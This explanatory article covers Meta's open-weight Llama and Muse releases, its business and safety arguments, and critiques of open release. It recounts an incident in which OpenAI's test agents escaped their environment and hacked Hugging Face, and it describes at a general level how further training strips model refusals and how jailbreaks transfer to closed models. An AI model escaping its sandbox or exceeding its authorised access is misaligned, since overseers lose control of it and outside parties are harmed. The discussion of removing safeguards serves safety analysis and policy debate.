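# Meta's open release of Llama and Muse models, its Frontier AI Framework, and the charge of cutting corners on safety

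## Open weights, trailing developers and Meta's path from Llama to Muse

Meta Platforms, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds large language models, which are programs that write text and computer code and increasingly carry out tasks for users. From 2023 to 2025 it released them under the name Llama and let almost anyone download them for free. In April 2026 it started a new family, Muse, and it offers some of those models for download but keeps others on its own servers. For most of this period Meta was a trailing developer, meaning its best model was measurably weaker than the best available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were ahead of it, and none of them offered their strongest models for download.

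Meta's critics argue that a company that is behind its competitors has a reason to cut corners on safety or honest reporting in order to release sooner or look stronger. They add that once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the model if it was careless. Meta responds that open release helps it catch up and makes AI safer.

### What a person who downloads a model gets

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them, billions at a time, until the predictions are good, so most of what the developer paid for ends up in the weights. They are stored in ordinary files, and the software for running them is free, so anyone with the files and a big enough computer can run the model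 without anything further from the developer.

The largest model Meta has opened in the Muse family, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), and it runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model fits in that memory if each parameter takes one byte (816 gigabytes in all), but not if each takes two. For any single piece of text, the model uses only 42 billion of its parameters. At the memory speed Meta quotes, 1.2 terabytes a second, reading them takes roughly 35 milliseconds. The computers are expensive. Serving many users at once can take a lot of computing power and expertise, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes. People without the hardware can rent the model from one of several hosting companies.

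An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify, usually under a licence. People mostly modify these models by fine-tuning them, which means continuing the training on examples they choose. Meta encourages this and points users of Muse Spark Open to a tool for it.

Anyone free to modify a model can also modify its protections. A developer can train protective behaviour into the model, such as refusing to help with a weapon. These safeguards are in the weights, so they come with the download, but further training can weaken them. A developer can also run filters, monitoring and account controls around the model. These system-level safeguards stay on the host's computers, so someone running the model at home has none of them unless they build their own.

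The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters, and other people can use the model only through the developer's products or interface. If something goes wrong, the developer can ban an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. If it has released the weights openly, it can publish a better version and hope that people switch. Some closed models are more restricted than others. When Meta launched the original Muse Spark in April 2026, outsiders could use it only in Meta's apps or, for a few chosen partners, through a private preview. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) judged the model more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

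### Why the Open Source Initiative says Llama is not open source

For years Meta called Llama "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has objected since Llama 2. Its objection is based on points 5 and 6 of its ten-point definition, which bar a licence from discriminating against persons or groups and from restricting fields of endeavour.

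The Llama 2 licence breaks both. It required a special licence from Meta for any product with more than 700 million monthly users and barred people from using Llama 2 to train other language models, as Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) reported. An attached policy also ruled out certain purposes. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative granted that Meta may well want to limit use by competitors, but said that doing so means the licence is not open source. It opposed limits on purpose because nobody knows in advance what a technology will turn out to be good for. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets. Meta's policy excluded work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, though both fields have plenty of beneficial uses.

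After Llama 3's release, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* repeated both complaints and added that the newer licences shut out people in the European Union. That last claim may be too broad, because the matching passage in the Llama 4 licence, as quoted by a commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum, concerns the multimodal models (those that take in images as well as text).

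None of this depends on whether Meta published its training data or code. The Initiative has a separate, newer definition for AI systems, but said it did not need that definition here because the licence fails the older rules for software. It is hard to see how Meta could dispute that failure.

The definition is awkward for safety, though. A licence that forbids building weapons restricts a field of endeavour, so it cannot satisfy the Initiative. Such a clause also doesn't physically stop anybody. Whether a model counts as open source therefore has little bearing on how dangerous its release is, and "open-weight" is the more useful term.

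Meta now uses that term itself for Muse Spark Open. Unlike Llama 2's licence, the model's licence lets people train smaller models from it, but a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it may sell access, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek sets no such revenue limit. Meta has also released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with neither kind of restriction. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act relaxes certain documentation duties for truly open-source models that pose no systemic risk.

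### From Llama to Muse, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 Meta offered Llama 1 to researchers, who had to apply for access and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which let downloaders share copies with one another. Meta asked websites to remove the weights, but this did not affect copies people had already downloaded. Because one person with access had shared the weights, Meta's vetting no longer limited who could get them, and Llama 1 differed from an open-weight model only in what users were legally allowed to do with it. That July Meta released Llama 2 for general download and allowed commercial use.

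| Date | Event | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama 1; the leak follows in early March | Approved researchers, then anyone |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters | Open |
| 3 February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 ("the 2025 framework") | Does not apply |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open |
| Mid-2025 | Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new unit under Alexandr Wang | Does not apply |
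| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters | Open |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open |

Meta's 2025 framework set out which models would be too dangerous to release, and Meta replaced it in April 2026. Reviewers panned Llama 4, and a dispute followed over how Meta had presented the model's benchmark scores. Within months, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Wang, in charge of the new unit. The unit's first product was closed, which *Life After Llama* described as a pivot away from the open-weights strategy.

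The pivot was only partial. Meta said at the time that it hoped to open later versions, as Kahn reported, and it did. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced a small model made by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. Two months later Meta released an open version of Muse Spark, three days after launching a stronger model. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), that stronger model is available only through the company's own interface and coding product. Wang has said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie. Meta then launched Muse Ember, a small, cheap model, through its interface on 9 November, as Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reported.

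Meta trailed other leading developers in the Llama years, but by autumn 2026 it was two points behind the leader on one general index. In April 2026, Muse Spark scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%. In October, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder Full 56 points on its general index. Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that this put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

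### Why a developer that is behind may cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal account of how competition reduces safety precautions. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so each increase in safety reduces a team's speed by an equal amount. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

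Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, but as *e* rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has capability 1.0 and chooses safety 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.2. A trailing team with capability 0.7 can beat that score only by choosing safety below 0.5. If it chooses safety just below 0.5 and wins, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to just over 50%.

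If the trailing team holds back, the leader wins and succeeds 80% of the time, which is worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) to the trailing team. If it undercuts the leader, it gets slightly less than 0.5. The trailing team therefore does better by undercutting only when *e* is above 0.375, so it stays careful and loses unless it minds its rival's success enough to take the risk.

The leader can anticipate this. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is enmity, or at 1 if that fraction exceeds 1. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 when enmity is 1, 0.6 when enmity is 0.5, and 1, or complete safety, when enmity is 0.3 or below. The leader always wins in this version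 of the model, but the threat of being overtaken can make it take less care.

The result changes when each team knows only its own capability. Each team's safety then equals *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. For two teams at full enmity, safety is half of capability, which is 0.5 for the stronger team and 0.35 for the weaker. In this case the weaker team plans to take less care than the stronger one, but it still loses.

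The model only partly supports the suspicion that trailing developers cut corners on safety. Public benchmarks give AI companies a fair idea of their rivals' capabilities, and under those conditions the model predicts lower safety at the leading company. In the model, more enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding more teams usually does too. Disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

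A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong and colleagues objected to the trade-off itself, arguing that a team may need a degree of safety for its AI to work in the real world at all. The commenter also proposed adding a government regulator to the model. The point about safety holds for reliability, since customers notice when an agent deletes their files, but it is weaker for refusals of dangerous requests, because an ordinary customer would not notice if an AI lacked them.

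Two other omissions matter more for Meta. The first is that a team in the model cannot give its capability away. Each team's *c* is fixed, whereas an open release lifts everyone below the released model up to its level. To extend the example by hand, suppose the team at 0.7 publishes its weights and a third team rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The leader's margin is still 0.3, so with public information its safety does not change. If the leader published instead, the margin would vanish and its safety would fall to zero. By this reasoning, a trailing developer's open release disturbs the race much less than a leader's would. Armstrong and colleagues even list sharing technologies among the ways to reduce enmity. But the second omission is the main worry about open weights, that strangers will download a finished AI model and misuse it. In the paper's model, disaster comes only from the winning team's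 own project.

The model also assumes that a team cares only about the race. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising in its apps and could continue to do so if another company built the best AI, so its enmity ought to be low. In the example, a team with enmity below 0.375 has no reason to undercut. But a company that expects to depend on a rival's models in its own products has more to lose, and Meta's $14.3 billion investment in a minority stake in Scale AI suggests that it is concerned about coming second.

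## Meta's case that open release helps it catch up and makes AI safer

Meta has set out its case for open release three times. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In February 2025, Meta published a short statement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), with the 2025 framework. On 10 August 2026, the day Muse Glimmer came out, Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

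These texts contain a business argument and a safety argument. The business argument could be right even if open release makes nobody safer, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Why give away an expensive model

Zuckerberg's letter argues that giving Llama away does not undercut Meta's revenue in the way that publishing OpenAI's models would undercut OpenAI's, because Meta sells advertising. OpenAI charges for access to its models and would lose customers if anyone could download them.

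In return, Meta hopes for help from developers, who write tools for the free models and find cheaper ways to run them, and from chipmakers, who tune their hardware to them. Meta runs its models for billions of people, so it gains a lot from small savings. If it spent $10 billion a year on running models (a made-up figure), a 5% saving would be worth $500 million. To win over developers, Zuckerberg estimated that running the largest Llama 3.1 model on their own machines would cost about half as much as using GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time.

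Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, six inference engines (programs for running models efficiently) could run it and seven outside platforms offered access to it. This support shows that outsiders are willing to run and offer the model, but not that they have improved it. The speed gains Mint lists came from Meta, which contributed faster routines to one of the engines. Meta claims that individual routines ran up to 3.95 times as fast, but a complete run on one AMD chip got only 3% faster, presumably because those routines take up little of the total time.

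Zuckerberg also gave a defensive reason for open release in the letter. He complained that Apple's rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor again. If Meta's apps relied on a closed model, its owner could raise the price or change the terms. A widely used open model would protect Meta from that.

Sceptics have described much the same motive less kindly. A reader commenting on LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024) thought Mark Zuckerberg simply didn't want to be tied to Microsoft. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that others said Meta had arrived late and wanted to open up the field with a free model. If anything, these comments support the business argument.

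### Commoditizing the complement

Economists call two products complements when people tend to buy them together, like cars and petrol. If petrol gets cheaper, people want more cars. A carmaker therefore gains when petrol becomes a commodity, meaning that many companies sell an interchangeable product and compete its price down. The programmer Joel Spolsky used this idea to explain why companies support free software in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002).

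In one of his examples, the chip company Transmeta paid Linus Torvalds to keep working on Linux, the operating system he created. A processor is no use without an operating system, so a free operating system leaves customers with more money for processors. Similarly, IBM supported open-source software because it was becoming a consulting company and could charge businesses for help using the software.

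Meta's own precedent is the Open Compute Project, through which the company, then called Facebook, began publishing designs for its servers and data centres in 2011. Other companies ordered equipment built to the same designs, suppliers made more of it, and the price fell. In his letter, Zuckerberg credits the project with saving Meta billions of dollars. Servers are an input for Meta rather than a complement, but the company gains when either gets cheaper.

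AI models are a bit of both. Meta uses them to run its apps, and people use them to make posts and advertisements that appear in those apps. Free models also limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, which leaves them with less money to stay ahead.

The two precedents differ from Llama in who pays. Many companies write code for Linux, and buyers of Open Compute servers pay for their own. Outsiders can share the cost of making Llama run well, but Meta bears the cost of training it, which is a large part of a model's cost and is not offset by downloads. Another LWN reader complained that only Meta can train Llama.

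Meta's wish for cheap models is also in tension with its wish for Llama to become the standard. Models are a commodity only if customers can easily switch between them, which means they can also switch away from Meta's. They do seem to switch readily. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), climbed the usage charts within weeks of its launch. With such alternatives available, Meta gets cheap models whether or not it releases one. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Sing Tao Headline's *Meta新AI模型传「闭源」* (2025), its researchers have already used open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba while training a new one codenamed Avocado. The argument about price therefore gives Meta a reason to want good open models to exist, but to justify paying for one itself, it needs the argument about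 standards or a reason to distrust the alternatives.

### What happens when Meta has something to sell

Spolsky also offers Sun Microsystems as a cautionary case. Sun sold computers, yet it promoted Java, a programming language designed to let the same program run on any company's computers. That made Sun's computers easier to replace. A company that sells access to AI models takes the same risk if it gives away its best one.

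Meta has moved towards selling access to its models, which greatly weakens the letter's premise that this is not its business. According to the Bloomberg report, by December 2025 Zuckerberg was concentrating on models that could make money, and managers had told some employees to stop talking publicly about open source and Llama while Meta reconsidered both. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed the following April, The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* observed that the company's enormous spending would eventually have to pay for itself. Muse Wonder, its stronger successor, was to power the paid version of Meta's assistant, according to NewsBricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026). In its essay, Meta also promises an auction in which people bid for extra computing power.

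Zuckerberg's view of what a lead is worth has also changed. In 2024 he argued that competition was so close that Meta would lose little advantage by giving away any one model. In 2026 he called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". The two statements are compatible if Meta gives away models that are behind the best and keeps those that match it, which is roughly what it has done. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the approach a hedge, open enough to win over developers but closed where the biggest models give an edge, and noted that Alibaba had also kept its most powerful new models to itself.

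Zuckerberg said openly that release suited Meta's business, so none of this makes the 2024 letter dishonest. But it does mean that Meta's commitment was only as firm as its business reasons. Meta sounded firmer in its 2025 statement, writing that "Open sourcing AI is not optional" and calling it essential to American leadership in technology and national security. But in the framework published with that statement, Meta accepted that some models may be too dangerous to release, which the Center for AI Policy welcomed as a concession. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that by July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would need to be careful about what it opened.

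### Outside scrutiny and stolen weights

Meta's simplest safety claim is that more people can look for faults in an open model. The 2025 statement says Meta learns from independent assessments, and the 2026 essay compares the process to open-source software, where many people find weaknesses and users upgrade to a corrected version.

The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code to find and fix a faulty line. One LWN reader compared the weights to a compiled program, with the training data as the nearest thing to source code. Outsiders can still test how the model behaves, and with the weights they can also examine its internal calculations or see how easily further training removes its refusals. Their findings are useful for building the next model but help less with copies people have already downloaded.

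Zuckerberg also argued in the 2024 letter that closed models would not stay closed. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to prevent theft. A compact copy of Muse Spark Open, for example, would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. On his argument, keeping models closed would mainly deprive start-ups and universities of access.

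This argument is decent if the worry is a rival government but weaker if the worry is criminals, because a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, whereas an open release gives it to everyone. The Llama 1 leak doesn't settle the matter, because Meta had already sent those weights to outside researchers. Even if theft is likely eventually, delaying it has some value, and Zuckerberg himself later estimated that two months matter a great deal.

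### Balance of power

Zuckerberg bases his case in the 2026 essay on the broader claim that AI is safest when many people have it. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, meaning one far better than any human, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, the advantage would disappear and trials would be fairer than today. He makes the same argument about computer security. One person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that ability, people would use it to repair their systems.

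The lawyer example works because a court has a judge and each side gets to answer the other. Attackers and defenders in computer security are less evenly matched, because an attacker needs only one way in and a defender has to close them all.

A small calculation shows when the security argument holds. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and anyone using a given model finds each flaw with probability *p*. The defenders search first and repair what they find, then the attackers search independently with the same model. The probability that a particular flaw is still open and the attackers find it is *p*(1 − *p*), so their chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

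| Chance that the model finds each flaw | Chance that the attackers get in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Both sides have the same tool in every row of the table, yet the danger rises tenfold before it falls again. Zuckerberg's long-run claim concerns the bottom of the table, where AI finds nearly everything and most code becomes provably secure. He may well be right about that, but the more dangerous stages in the middle of the table come first.

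The calculation makes simplifications that both weaken and strengthen Meta's case. Two people using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves fewer for attackers and helps Meta's case. But repairs are often slow, and if defenders fix only nine in ten of the flaws they find, attackers with a perfect model still get in 65% of the time. The calculation also assumes that defenders search first, a head start that a public release doesn't give them. Meta's essay proposes a head start for the government, in which AI companies would share unfinished versions of their models so that officials could secure critical systems before release. That is sensible, but it depends on giving some defenders access before everyone else.

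Zuckerberg also answers that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models. This is plausible for governments and large companies but much less so for a hospital. It also means that safety comes from this advantage, which open weights alone do not provide.

The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because giving everyone a tool for designing harmful compounds does not make anyone immune to them. Zuckerberg accepts that this risk needs different treatment, and proposes controls on physical materials and faster approval of new medicines. He also observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have. He says the strategy should change if harmful examples start to appear. Meta could not, however, take back a model people had already downloaded. The LWN readers had disagreed on the same question. One thought attack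 was so much easier than defence that sufficiently powerful AI should never be open, and another replied that the knowledge is already widespread and production is the hard part.

Zuckerberg also addresses the danger that people lose control of AI altogether. His remedy is to have many AI agents, each serving a different person, keep one another in check. He adds that people won't adopt agents they cannot trust, so if billions adopt them, the problem of making them serve people's interests must have been solved. That doesn't follow, because people can judge whether an agent books the right flight but not how a far more capable version would behave. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, asked why Meta thinks anyone could control something so much smarter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

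The essay itself describes how the balance could fail. An AI that improves itself might get a hundred times more out of the same computers and overpower everyone else combined. Zuckerberg proposes that several companies reach that stage at about the same time while devoting most of their computing power to ordinary people's goals. That would be a balance among a few companies with enormous data centres, and downloadable weights would add little to it.

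### The Hugging Face attack

A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave a real example of Meta's argument about defenders. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, and the intruders were AI agents belonging to OpenAI. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* recounts that OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on a test of hacking ability, and that they escaped from the test environment. They uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, used it to run code on the company's computers, and spread to several internal systems over a weekend.

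Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which meant feeding real attack commands to a model. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model itself also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

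In his essay, Zuckerberg cites the case as an example of a company relying on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack, but does not say the model repaired anything. According to ChinaTalk, the writer Dwarkesh Patel, who read the later investigations closely, saw no evidence that open models had provided significant defence during the attack. Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite told CNBC that the model had helped contain the attack very quickly. Both could be right, since a company that knows which passwords an intruder has touched can cancel them.

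The case shows that running a capable model on one's own computers can be valuable in an emergency. How far this supports open release depends on whether closed developers can offer the same help. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work, but only after the attack. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by CNA, wanted companies to offer more of this access without dropping their safeguards. Hugging Face also said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

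But as Yadav points out in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, special-access programmes are by invitation and barely cover poorer countries, so a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with whatever is publicly available. He concludes that most countries should build their defences on open models. This is probably the best independent support for Meta's position. His argument also covers the need to keep sensitive data in-house, which special access doesn't meet.

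The same freedom helps attackers. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs told Axios, in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), that downloaded copies of open models will never have the filters that leading developers can add to their own models. Yet keeping the weights private did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that the attacking models were closed and that OpenAI had deliberately loosened their safeguards for the test.

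Meta has to weigh safety training against usefulness to defenders in its own releases. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. If that training makes the model refuse to handle attack code, defenders won't be able to use it for that work, just as they couldn't use the closed models. Both defenders and attackers could remove the refusals with further training.

### What Meta asks for, and what it keeps closed

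In his essay, Zuckerberg also asks the American government to keep restricting chip exports to rival countries and to make data centres and power plants easier to build. He opposes rules that would slow American releases by even a month, as well as restrictions on foreign open models. He wants looser limits on training data and legal protection for distilling one model from another.

Meta's principles and interests overlap on distillation. Zuckerberg defends it as the freedom to learn from anything one can observe, but it also helps trailing developers most, mainly at the leaders' expense. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg may still be right, but a trailing developer would probably ask for the freedom to distill whatever it believed about the balance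 of power.

In the essay he says the "most dangerous scenario" is one where leading companies train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Two months later Meta kept Muse Wonder closed and opened only the weaker Muse Spark Open, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict him, because Meta lets customers use Muse Wonder rather than keeping it for itself, and he had promised only "some open source models".

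But if selling access is enough, OpenAI and Anthropic pass the same test. And if concentration of power is the danger, Meta's control over Muse Wonder matters, because Meta can set the price, change the rules or switch the model off. Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, and he proposes a check on his own authority by giving its independent directors a role in release decisions. According to a word count by PPC Land, the essay never mentions advertising, the business that pays for Meta's AI work.

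## The case that open release is itself the safety shortcut

One criticism of Meta is that publishing a capable model's weights is itself a safety shortcut, because the company gives up precautions that a closed developer keeps. This criticism would apply even if Meta had skipped no tests and hidden no results. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) set out the argument at length four months after Meta released Llama 2.

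They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, and they thought the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some later models to give real help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and they recommended that developers keep those models' weights private, at least at first.

The argument has four premises. A developer cannot undo a release, other people can train away the model's refusals, nobody sees what they then do with the model, and the developer saves the cost of running safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) state the first three in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, writing that open models can be "modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede the same three points in *Frontier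 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, although several of them work for Zhipu AI, the Chinese company whose open model Hugging Face used after the July break-in.

### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, whose release the company could not reverse in the same way.

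Software companies have a milder version of this problem, since many users never install updates. But an ordinary security patch protects the person who installs it. Seger and colleagues point out that a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version.

In a made-up example, a developer releases a model with a dangerous flaw, and someone finds the flaw 30 days later. If the model is closed, the developer fixes it in another 10 days, so people can exploit it for 40 days. If the model is open, the old copies keep the flaw and stay useful for 540 days, until better free models make them not worth running, so the exposure lasts 13.5 times as long.

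This ratio assumes that the flaw was there from the first day, that the closed developer's fix works completely, and that nobody with an open copy updates it. It shrinks quickly when those assumptions change. It also measures days rather than harm, so it ignores how many people use each model and what they do with it.

| Change to the example | Closed exposure | Open exposure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
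| None | 40 days | 540 days | 13.5 |
| Better free models replace the open copies after 180 days | 40 days | 180 days | 4.5 |
| The closed developer's fix stops only 80% of the misuse | 140 days | 540 days | 3.9 |
| 90% of open use moves to a corrected version on day 40 | 40 days | 90 days | 2.3 |
| The developer hosts the model for 60 days, then publishes corrected weights | 40 days | 40 days | 1 |

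When a fix or update is partial, the figure is an average. For example, if 20% of the misuse continues for the remaining 500 days, that adds 100 days.

Updates help much more with accidents than with misuse. If a model gives bad medical advice, the hospitals using it will want the corrected version. If it helps people break into computers, the 10% who don't update probably include the people who wanted it for hacking. For accidents, open release could even lead to less exposure than closed release. If outsiders found the flaw on day 5 and every user had updated by day 15, the exposure would be shorter than the closed model's 40 days.

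Hosting a model before publishing its weights helps against both, but only for flaws found before the weights are published. Zhipu did this with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access and offered it through an interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Meta's handling of Muse Spark had a similar effect, whatever its reasons, because it ran the closed model for 190 days before releasing an open version. But without the weights, outsiders could not use that time to test how well the model's refusals survived further training.

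### Refusals that do not last

Tse and colleagues note that once the weights are public, safety training is the only one of the developer's protections that still applies. Researchers have repeatedly found it fragile. Removing a model's refusals takes little effort compared with building the model, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. They think developers can at best make doing so expensive.

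A company may also weaken a model's refusals, without intending to or noticing, by training the model on its own harmless documents.

Once someone skilled has deliberately altered an open model and republished it, ordinary users can download that version. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with their safeguards deliberately trained out are already in circulation. Altered open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, which is probably the clearest case of serious harm from open weights so far. The largest language models are harder to misuse in this way because altering and running them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the danger from frontier open models.

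*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can still talk even heavily protected closed models out of their safeguards. A closed model's developer can at least respond once it learns of a trick. Opening one model can also expose weaknesses in others. Seger and colleagues describe an attack that researchers developed using open weights, including Llama 2's, and that then worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

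### Safeguards meant to survive further training

If refusals are too shallow, a developer can try not to teach the model dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They flagged training documents using a list of suspicious biology terms. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, a little over 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small program reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

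They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. The test questions covered biology related to biological threats but harmless in itself. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, but on unrelated subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text) from the relevant field. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, although it quickly broke the main rival defence.

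These are good results, but the models were small, less capable than others of their size, and tested on one subject. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one. The researchers suspect that finding good training material would be a bigger obstacle, since the harmless research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

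Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models did well when the questions came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. A second defence, which disrupts a model's processing of the topic, largely stopped this, but no combination of defences resisted both further training and supplied text. The team notes that a model may add little in such cases, because a person who can search for the information could read it without the model.

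It is unclear how far the method extends to other dangers. Casper and colleagues report that filtering failed in a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that it seems to work better for whole fields of science than for tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where harmful and useful knowledge overlap closely. That is a problem for Meta because Muse Spark Open is a coding model, and removing everything about security flaws from its training data would presumably make it worse at fixing them.

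Researchers have also proposed dozens of ways to make a finished model resist tampering, but for a long time they tested these against different attacks and with different measures, which made the results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. Tse and colleagues find that attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have tended to hide it rather than remove it. They want developers who publish weights to report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk than they would for a closed model. *Beyond the Binary* urges these developers to invest in built-in safeguards but describes such safeguards as early-stage, so Meta could not have solved the problem by adopting an existing method.

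### What the developer does not see or pay for

A developer that keeps its model closed can look for patterns of abuse across accounts. If it lets customers fine-tune the model through its interface, it can also inspect the examples they use. The developer can do neither with a downloaded copy. Even researchers who study open models struggle to find out how widely the models have spread and what people do with them.

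Companies that rent out open models can still add filters and watch for abuse, so use of the models doesn't always go unseen. But someone planning serious misuse can look for a host that does neither.

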